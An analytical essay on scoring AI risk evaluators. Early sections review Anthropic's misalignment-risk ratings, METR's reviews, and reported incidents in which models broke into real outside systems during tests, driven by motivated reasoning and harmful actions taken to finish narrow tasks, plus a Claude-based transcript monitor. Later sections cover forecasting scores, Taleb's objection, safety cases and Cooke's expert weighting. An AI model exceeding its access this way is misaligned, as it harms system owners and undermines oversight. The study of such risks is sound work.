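Anthropic has also rated the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. It first called this sabotage risk and later misalignment risk. The first rating was for the 2025 pilot report, which METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

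| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models up to July 15, including an unreleased one | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. These were the four break-ins into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

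Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two habits of the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both habits in earlier system cards, so the incidents revealed little new about the models' character. The company's evaluators apparently had not expected these habits to lead to real break-ins, or had given that possibility too little weight.

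One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, with an early version of Opus 4.6. A record of it was already in Anthropic's files when Anthropic rated the model's sabotage risk in February and when METR agreed with the rating in March, but neither knew about the incident. Their judgments may have been reasonable given what they had read, but both lacked the kind of evidence that later led Anthropic to raise the rating.

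Anthropic started looking for such cases only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. This is a critic's reading, but the timing suggests that Anthropic might have kept its lower rating in August if OpenAI had not disclosed its failure first.

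After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were similarly severe. This is much better evidence than the earlier absence of reports, because Anthropic could check that the search found cases it already knew about. However, the search depends on a Claude model to recognize misconduct by other Claude models.

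The incidents do not prove that the earlier ratings were wrong, because those ratings were about contributing to a global catastrophe, and breaking into a few computer systems during a test is far less serious. The incidents were a warning, like the eroded O-rings on the Shuttle's early flights. Unlike NASA's officials, Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of the risk, which was the better response.

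The company's argument still pointed to "very low", as Mowshowitz had noticed, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. This can be perfectly consistent. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,700. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 20%, the overall risk becomes about 1 in 480. The argument hasn't changed, but the risk is three and a half times higher. For very small risks, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the number the argument produces.

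This calculation is hard to repeat for the August report because its main claims are in words. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert abilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. If they do have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe required strong covert abilities, severe misalignment and a failure of safeguards, and that these were independent. One reader might put their probabilities at 20%, 5% and 40%, which gives a risk of 0.4%. Another might choose 10%, 1% and 30%, which gives 0.03%. Both are ordinary readings of the words, but the first risk is about 13 times the second.

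In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the August report for METR. They described their review as relatively lightweight. After hearing from Anthropic, they changed some wording but none of their conclusions. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in the spring and about misalignment in October, but accepted the company's overall rating both times. The two organisations may agree because the risk is low, but anyone who knew only that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe could make the same judgment. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of good judgment if they had identified one model as much more dangerous than the rest and later evidence had confirmed it.

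### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and "low" means 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.009. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would need about 77 such years to consider the lower estimate twice as likely, and both the models and their safeguards will have changed completely long before then.

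Some judgments about the risks of a general release can't be tested because the release doesn't happen. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead gave a limited number of partners access for defensive work. Anthropic also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

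Anthropic's thresholds did not require it to withhold the model, and the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason it did so. A list of which thresholds were crossed would therefore omit one of the most important release decisions of the year, and an evaluator's record on those thresholds would be an incomplete guide to how good the company's decisions were.

A model can also do harm without a public release. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic disclosed a more capable model, Model 2, which its staff used heavily but which it did not plan to release. Anyone checking a safety judgment about Model 2 would have to look for incidents inside the company, where outsiders can see very little.

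### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also decide whether to release models by comparing them with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and these decisions are hard to score for the same reasons. When OpenAI first rated a model's biological risk as "high" in 2025, it described this as a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A company might sensibly want strong safeguards at a 20% chance of danger, so counting such a rating as a false alarm when the model turns out to be less capable would discourage caution.

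Outside reviewers can make companies easier to compare by asking them the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered the same four weeks at every company, whereas the companies' own reports may use different definitions and cover different periods. But METR studied the companies' internal use of AI, so the assessment doesn't show how well they judged their releases.

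### Medical devices and driverless cars

Better records exist for some narrower AI systems. In the United States, makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. If a device later proves faulty, the maker may have to correct it or take it off the market. The FDA publishes these recalls, so researchers can check whether a device it allowed was later recalled.

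With enough devices, even modest overconfidence would be detectable. Suppose reviewers were 95% sure that each of 100 devices would not need a recall within two years. They should expect about five recalls. If their confidence was justified and the devices failed independently, the chance of ten or more recalls would be only about 3%.

But FDA reviewers do not normally state such a probability. For most AI devices, they decide whether the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A recall does not necessarily mean that this decision was wrong, and the fault may have nothing to do with the AI. A device that hasn't been recalled may also be making mistakes that nobody has noticed. Recalls help show which kinds of device fail, but they can't show whether the reviewers were calibrated.

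Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, judges its releases under conditions closer to those of weather forecasters. It has to approve new versions of its driving software before they carry passengers, and the cars then drive millions of miles on public roads. Serious crashes are much harder to overlook than a break-in recorded in one transcript among millions. The company has recalled its software several times after cars already in service revealed faults that its approvals had missed.

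Suppose Waymo approved a software version expecting two crashes with injuries per million miles, or about 20 over 10 million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of 30 or more would be only 2%, but if the true rate was twice as high, it would be about 95%. An approval based on a stated crash rate could therefore be checked within months, provided the company didn't replace the software too often.

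Deaths are much rarer. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, they would still have a 37% chance of driving their first 100 million miles without a death.

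## Whether evaluators should be scored

Regulators could use Waymo's crash record to tell within months whether an approval was too optimistic, but no comparable record exists for the companies that build general-purpose AI models. Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers think organisations should create such records by asking experts for probabilities and scoring them against what happens. Critics doubt that the scores would be informative when the feared event is very rare or its severity has no upper limit.

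### The case for keeping score

The fullest argument for scoring comes from intelligence analysis. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, described how critics blamed US agencies for missing the September 11 attacks and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency can respond to such blame by raising the alarm more readily after a missed threat and less readily after a false alarm, a cycle Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong". Neither change makes the agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

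Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, give numbers that illustrate the difference. They are hypothetical, but roughly match the skill of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters in the IARPA tournament. Here they are applied to 100 dangerous AI systems and 100 safe ones:

| Evaluator | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, slow to raise the alarm | 50 | 31 |
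| Ordinary, quick to raise the alarm | 84 | 67 |
| Skilled, slow to raise the alarm | 50 | 16 |
| Skilled, quick to raise the alarm | 84 | 50 |

Blaming an ordinary evaluator for a missed danger may raise the number of dangerous systems caught from 50 to 84, but it also more than doubles the false alarms. An evaluator needs greater skill to catch as many dangerous systems with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers think scoring would help people gain this skill, though they admitted that nobody knew how much room there was for improvement.

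Scoring evaluators would give them feedback that intelligence analysts rarely get. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that intelligence agencies often hold analysts accountable for following procedures more than for being right. Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that managers had rated analysts for years on how well they followed these procedures, and that the agencies could have checked whether higher-rated analysts made more accurate forecasts. An AI company could likewise require second reviewers and structured reports for years without learning whether these make its verdicts more accurate.

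Scores would also help decision-makers choose whom to believe. Tetlock and colleagues imagine intelligence briefers telling a US president in the autumn of 2019 that they had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They suggest that the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers could show how accurate their earlier estimates had been. Scores would similarly help a chief executive decide how much weight to give two safety reviewers when one is 95% confident that a system is safe and the other is 70% confident.

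Keeping score also forces people to say something testable. Tetlock and Mellers made up a forecast that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its current policy, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp shift towards either confrontation or conciliation. Whoever made that forecast could claim to have been right whatever happened. So could an AI company that rates a risk "very low but not negligible". Tetlock and Mellers propose a "clairvoyance test", under which a question is clear enough if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will this model pose an unacceptable risk?" fails the test, but "Will any of these five outside teams get past the model's bioweapon safeguards by March 1?" comes close to passing once someone defines "get past".

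They also want to separate judgments of fact from judgments of value. An analyst who fears that policymakers will ignore a threat may exaggerate its probability, as physicians may have done with pneumonia. The Brier score penalises such exaggeration. Analysts should report what they believe, and elected officials should decide how much risk to accept. If an official can't tolerate even a 1% chance of missing a weapons program, the official can act on a 1% estimate without pressing the analysts to say 20%.

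Intelligence officials have objected that they deal with unique events, to which probabilities don't apply. Tetlock and Mellers accept part of this, since a single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. But they reply that hundreds of forecasts together can show whether an analyst is calibrated. This reply is much weaker for someone who judges only a few AI releases a year.

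### How many clean releases it takes

Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 5% of its releases cause a serious incident. If the true rate were 5% and the releases were independent, the chance of n clean releases in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if results like those observed would have less than a 5% chance of occurring were it true. The chance is 5.1% for 58 clean releases and 4.8% for 59, so the company needs 59. If one release causes a serious incident, the company needs 93 releases in total.

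A company would need about 3,000 releases without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 0.1%. At one release a month, that would take about 250 years, while ruling out a 5% failure rate would take about five. These figures are optimistic because a company's models often share safeguards and so aren't independent, and the models released in year five will hardly resemble those from year one.

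Scoring the evaluators' probabilities doesn't remove this problem. If the true chance of failure is 5% and an evaluator says 1%, the average extra penalty under the Brier score is (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. The evaluator understated the risk fivefold, yet the expected score is only about 3% worse than that of a colleague who said 5%.

The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, is harsher. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the evaluator gave to what happened. Tetlock and colleagues mention it as an option for extreme risks because it severely penalizes people who assign a near-zero probability to an event that then occurs.

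| Penalty (lower is better) | Evaluator says 5% | Evaluator says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, clean release | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, failure | 0.9025 | 0.9801 |
| Brier, average if 5% fail | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |
| Logarithmic, clean release | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, failure | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Logarithmic, average if 5% fail | 0.199 | 0.240 |

With the logarithmic score, the overconfident evaluator's average penalty is 21% higher. The two scores differ more for smaller probabilities. If a failure happens, an evaluator who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets a Brier penalty of almost exactly 1, barely more than one who gave it a 1% chance. The logarithmic penalty is 13.8, three times as high as for 1%.

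But the harsher penalty applies only if a release fails. If 5% of releases fail, 20 in a row have a 36% chance of passing without a failure, and the evaluator who said 1% then has the better score under both rules. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who says one in a million has a 90% chance of being ahead of one who gives the correct figure after 100 releases. The logarithmic score gives evaluators a stronger reason to be honest about small risks, but it doesn't show which evaluator is right any sooner than the other rule does.

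Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. They add that nobody has found the point at which the methods stop helping. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that scoring is useless below, say, 5%, but it is no reason to trust a score for estimates of 1 in 10,000.

### Systems that stay on the shelf

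Even when failures are common, a company normally learns whether a system fails only if it releases that system. Suppose two reviewers, D and E, each judge a different set of 100 systems, and ten systems in each set would cause a serious incident. The company holds back every system they flag.

| | Reviewer D | Reviewer E |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged and held back | 20 | 60 |
| Dangerous systems among those | 8 | 9 |
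| Systems approved and released | 80 | 40 |
| Failures among those | 2 | 1 |

In both cases, 2.5% of the approved systems failed. If D and E gave every approved system a 97.5% chance of being safe, they would have the same Brier score. But D kept 12 safe systems off the market and E kept 51. The company can see that E flags more systems, but it can't tell whether E is too cautious or was given more dangerous systems.

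When a company withholds a system because reviewers judged it dangerous, it doesn't find out whether they were right. A doctor who X-rays only some patients has a similar gap in the record and could close it by X-raying everyone, but a company can't responsibly release systems it believes are dangerous just to check its reviewers' judgment. When reviewers disagree and the company releases a system anyway, it finds out whether the objectors were right. However, it will probably overrule the objections it finds least convincing, so these cases may make objectors look less accurate than they are.

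It is better to score evaluators on questions whose answers become known whether or not the company releases the system. For example, they can predict whether testers will get past the safeguards of an unreleased system. The result tests part of the reasoning behind the decision to withhold the system, though it doesn't show what millions of users would have done with it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

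A good warning can look wrong afterward because people acted on it. Tetlock and Mellers observe that if anyone in an intelligence agency had possessed usable information about the September 11 plot, the attacks would not have happened. Suppose a reviewer gives a 70% chance that users will break a model's safeguards within 90 days. The company then spends a month strengthening the safeguards, and they hold. The reviewer gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.01 of a colleague who said 10% and prompted no repairs.

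Organisers can reduce this unfairness by asking evaluators to predict what would happen if the company released the current version unchanged, and cancelling the question if the company changes it. But then the most useful warnings, those that prompt a change, go unscored, which is the problem of missing outcomes again. The company could recover some of these outcomes by keeping the old version and paying testers to attack it.

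Near misses also complicate scoring. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) consider a question about whether a clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea will kill someone by a certain date. If nobody dies, the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities get the worst scores, even if one nervous junior officer could have changed the outcome. They may be right to say that it almost happened, but any forecaster who was wrong can say the same. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, a forecaster who had predicted serious harm could have called the incidents a narrow escape, and one who had dismissed the danger could have called them proof that such break-ins do little harm. Asking separate questions about break-ins and the harm they cause would at least give each forecaster credit for the part they got right.

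### What people do when someone keeps score

Evaluators may look for ways to improve their scores without improving their judgment. A proper scoring rule discourages hedging, but a company that gives a bonus to its top scorer can encourage exaggeration. If ten evaluators all believe that a system has a 90% chance of being safe and nine of them say so, the tenth can say 100% and expect to win the bonus nine times in ten, because 100% scores best whenever the system is safe.

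Evaluators could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a weather forecaster gets a good Brier score more easily in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than in St. Louis. An evaluator who judges only minor updates to familiar models has the same advantage. Evaluators may also be tempted to copy a colleague with a good record. The copier's score will be good too, but the company may think it has two independent opinions when it has one.

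These problems have partial solutions. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament experiment that used a statistical model to adjust individual scores for the difficulty of the questions people chose. Forecasters who worked alone could not see anyone else's predictions.

Chang and colleagues mainly examined whether organisations should judge people by their results or by how they reach them. Many psychologists had favoured judging the process, because pressure to get results can make people anxious, less thoughtful and more attached to past decisions. Chang and colleagues objected that most of the evidence for this came from single laboratory sessions, in which people had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

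Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three groups and held each group accountable in a different way for ten months. All received the same training and could answer up to 137 questions about world events. The researchers judged one group only on accuracy and another only on process. Half of the process score came from activity, such as how often people updated forecasts and linked to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The third group's score combined accuracy and process.

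The average forecast of the group judged on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.28 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.30 for the combined group and 0.33 for the process group. Forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.41, but Chang and colleagues recruited them differently and did not train them, so that comparison is less reliable.

The advantage of process accountability was that people shared knowledge more effectively, in explanations that helped readers improve their own forecasts. These explanations matter in a release decision because executives and outside reviewers have to understand an evaluator's reasons as well as the probability. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept much of the benefit of each.

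The experiment is good evidence that scoring people on results doesn't have to harm their judgment. It is weaker evidence that judging people on their process is worse in general, since Chang and colleagues could try only one version of it, and a score that counts clicks on news stories is a crude measure of good thinking. The forecasters judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month, whereas evaluators judged on their estimates of catastrophe might spend their whole careers under the pressure of being judged without ever receiving a score.

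Evaluators may also care more about blame than about their scores. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but the public is harsher on underestimates of danger. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts whose only error was missing World War III shouldn't expect much praise. An evaluator who knows this may overstate small dangers whatever the scoring rule, and the underconfident Canadian analysts may have been doing something similar.

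An AI company has its own reason to avoid scoring its evaluators, because the first to publish scores could look less competent than a rival that keeps none. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge a similar risk for intelligence agencies, which may lose credibility for their mistakes instead of gaining it for their honesty if they publish their records.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, makes a more fundamental objection. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) argues that being good at yes-or-no forecasts doesn't mean being good at dealing with real losses. Taleb tells of a trader who thought the market would probably rise but had bet on a fall. The two were consistent, because if the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the average change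 is a loss of 2.3%.

The gap is widest for what statisticians call fat-tailed quantities, for which a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Suppose P(x) is the probability that a loss exceeds x. The contribution to the expected loss from all losses above a threshold K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is P(K), the probability of passing the threshold, times the loss at the threshold. The integral adds the damage beyond the threshold, and for fat-tailed losses it can be the larger term. A yes-or-no forecast covers only P(K).

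In a common model of fat tails, P(x) is proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α, called the tail index, means more extreme losses. The average of all losses above K is then K × α/(α − 1). Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage:

| Tail index α | Average loss if it exceeds $1 billion | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
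| 1.5 | $3 billion | $30 million |
| 1.15 | $7.7 billion | $77 million |
| 1 or less | No finite average | No finite value |

An evaluator who says 1% is right in every row, even though the expected loss in the third row is five times that in the first. The probability of a large loss can even fall while the expected loss rises. If a new safeguard prevents most moderate accidents but makes the remaining ones much worse, the chance of losing more than $1 billion might fall from 2% to 1% while the average loss in those cases rises from $1.5 billion to $7.7 billion. The expected loss would then rise from $30 million to $77 million. This is why Taleb thinks a good record on yes-or-no questions can sometimes be misleading.

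In 2022, Taleb and two co-authors applied this argument to superforecasting. Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to measure extreme risks, which the IARPA tournament had left out. They compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. They consider the two approaches complementary because better forecasts of small events, such as naval skirmishes, can give early warning of large ones.

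They also argued that Taleb himself needs probabilities. He wants society to take strong precautions against risks that could ruin it, but he accepts that some claims of such risks are frivolous. Telling which ones are serious requires at least a rough idea of how likely each risk is. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, denied that the approaches are complementary. They wrote that skill at estimating P(K) gives no information about the losses beyond K. They put the tail index for both pandemics and wars well below 1. They asked whether changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

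Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his strategy for hedging against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues answered that one track record proves little, especially when it can hide extreme risks, and that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. The same warning applies to AI companies, because an evaluator who approves every system and ignores rare disasters will have an excellent record until one happens.

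Taleb's own formula shows that the probability of a catastrophe matters, although he is right that it doesn't determine how bad the catastrophe would be. If the shape of the tail stays the same, an evaluator who understates that probability, P(K), tenfold also understates the expected loss tenfold. Tetlock's example of a pandemic probability changing from 1% to 10% therefore supports his case more than Taleb's example of a change from 15% to 17% weakens it. The practical weakness in Tetlock's case is that success with probabilities between 10% and 90% doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance.

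### Reviewing the argument instead of the person

If evaluators can't build a meaningful record on catastrophes, a company could examine their reasoning instead. Batalis recommends asking what every AI safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. Someone who picks Vientiane from a list of four cities as the capital of Laos may not have been able to name it without the list. Similarly, a model that scores well on a multiple-choice test may not be able to answer the questions without the options, however good the evaluator's record is.

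A safety case applies this kind of scrutiny to a whole decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method on an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The method has three stages. The developers first build the argument by breaking the main claim into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. They and others then search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument may fail. Finally, they decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

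A successful emergency drill might support the claim that a company would shut down a dangerous system within a day. One kind of defeater contradicts the claim itself, such as a past emergency in which the shutdown took a week. A second kind undermines the evidence, such as a finding that the drill's records are incomplete. A third kind weakens the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, even if the drill went perfectly, executives might hesitate to switch off a profitable product in a real emergency.

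Barrett and colleagues expect developers to be biased towards showing that their own system is safe. They recommend that developers first look for flaws in their own safety argument, partly through premortems. Colleagues who did not work on the argument then look for more flaws, and outsiders review it after them. The biases of developers and reviewers should partly cancel out, as with defence and prosecution lawyers. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

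The method treats a claim with a defeater, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until someone answers the defeater or accepts it as a minor remaining doubt. Strong evidence elsewhere can't make up for an unresolved defeater. The method has an advantage over scoring because it can stop an unsafe release before anyone is harmed, even if the company has never released anything similar.

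The method is much less successful at producing a probability. Barrett and colleagues examined one small part of the argument, the claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The company would have to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more and shut the system down within another. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for these steps, and allowing for doubts about the assumptions linking them to the evidence, gave an overall confidence of about 20%. A more conservative calculation, which adds up the doubts, gave zero.

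To be 95% confident in this part, a company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. An argument with 70 elements would require about 99.93% for each. People can't credibly claim such precision about whether executives will follow an emergency plan. The multiplication also assumes the elements are independent, although the same team and budget may affect several of them. Every extra claim a careful developer writes down also lowers the total, which penalises thoroughness.

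Many safety specialists already distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view and five had no clear opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their own probabilities to compare versions of an argument, not to state how safe a system is.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more consistent by asking 50 copies of a language model, playing experts in different fields, to estimate probabilities over several rounds. The panel gave similar answers each time. It put the chance that developers' incentives would discourage a shutdown at 67%, for example. But copies of one model can agree and all be wrong. To check whether the panel deserved trust, Barrett and colleagues scored its forecasts on 100 Metaculus questions against what had happened, and found them better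 calibrated than Metaculus's own forecasts.

Reviewing the argument doesn't entirely replace scoring the person, because somebody still has to judge whether a drill was realistic or a remaining doubt is minor, and such judgments can be overconfident too. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. Confidence in the forecaster comes from a track record, which the people who write and review safety cases don't yet have.

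### Which estimates a score can test

Catastrophes are too rare for scoring to work on estimates of their probability. No company will make enough releases for a scoring rule to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and if a catastrophe did happen, a bad score would come too late to help. Taleb also objects that even a correct probability would leave out the size of the loss. For these estimates, a company has to rely on reviewing the argument.

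Neither objection applies to a question such as whether testers will break a safeguard this month, because the answer will be clear and the probability of a break is often well above 5%. Missing outcomes and self-defeating warnings are serious problems for scoring release verdicts, but they matter much less for test results that arrive whatever the company decides. Bad incentives can distort any scoring system, which is a reason to design it carefully. Unscored evaluators also have incentives, such as wanting to please whoever wants the launch.

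A good record on near-term questions shouldn't give an evaluator special authority on catastrophes, because in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy was almost unrelated to people's views on catastrophe. But an evaluator's record can still show that an argument is weak. A company might rate a catastrophe as very unlikely because its evaluators are 95% sure a safeguard will hold. If a quarter of the safeguards they were that sure of have failed, the company needs a better reason for its rating.

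## How a company or regulator could score its evaluators

A company can score predictions about test results directly, but not estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Two methods are meant to produce useful judgments when nobody will learn the answer soon. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have done well on other questions whose answers can be checked. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of another skilled group.

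### Cooke's classical model

Cooke, a mathematician, proposed his model with two colleagues in 1988, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about and a set of seed questions whose answers the organisers can check. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that, in the expert's judgement, the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

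Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts answer these no better than other people, and their answers don't predict how well they judge their own subject. Unpublished data and forthcoming reports are better sources. An AI company has plenty of both, since it is always running tests whose results most of its evaluators haven't seen.

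An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score, which Cooke calls "statistical accuracy", is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those percentages through bad luck. To calculate it, the organisers first measure the mismatch

M = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

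where pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in interval i and sᵢ is the share that did. With N seed questions, 2N × M roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is calibrated, and a standard table then gives the probability.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to interval i and rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that the interval takes up. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over that range scores zero.

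Suppose three evaluators predict a new model's scores on ten tests, each marked from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each evaluator uses one range for all ten tests, with 50 as the middle value.

| Evaluator | 90% range | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 to 80 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 47% |
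| G | 30 to 70 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.173 | 53% |
| H | 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

The weights are proportional to the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined judgment its best score on the seed questions. Here it excludes H, whose ranges are the narrowest but miss six of the ten true values. G gets slightly more weight than F because G's ranges are narrower and still reasonably calibrated.

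Suppose the company asks how likely it is that users will find more than 20 working jailbreaks in the first month. F's answers imply a 30% chance, G's 10% and H's 1%. The combined estimate is 14% with equal weights and 19% with performance weights. The company would take the risk more seriously with performance weights because they exclude its most overconfident evaluator.

Real experts differ at least as much as these three. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The performance-weighted combination gave 65% of the weight to one expert and 35% to another, and had a calibration score of 0.93. The equally weighted combination scored 0.04, even though its 90% ranges were a third wider. Across 33 studies, only about a quarter of the experts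 had a calibration score above 0.05.

Experts don't seem to know which of their colleagues to trust, so the organisers still need the seed questions. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them also worked badly.

Cooke's model puts calibration first, which is not always what a release decision needs. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) compares two forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, which Cooke treats as a reason to distrust that kind of score. But a company deciding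 which systems to release would much rather have the second forecaster, who separates the cases perfectly and whose probabilities it can correct. Cooke's model is better suited to planning for a quantity, where the main danger is a range that is too narrow.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

Performance weights ought to do well on the seed questions, because those questions determine the weights. The organisers also need to know whether the weights do well on other questions, but they can rarely check this directly because they usually turn to experts when no data exist. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later learned the answers to the main questions in only two of 45 older studies.

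Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights with 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two kinds of weight were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins would be about two in ten million.

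The advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, slightly below the 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. The narrower range would help a company decide how many people to hire for its jailbreak team, but a company preparing for a bad surprise loses little by keeping the wider range from equal weights.

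Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the model works outside the seed questions and whether it gives experts a reason to be honest on each question. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and predicted the removed one. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, and luck alone would produce at least 9 wins about a fifth of the time. Cooke replied that this test is biased, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who answered it badly. He split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. This is stronger evidence, though the comparisons are not fully independent, because each study supplied two with the same experts.

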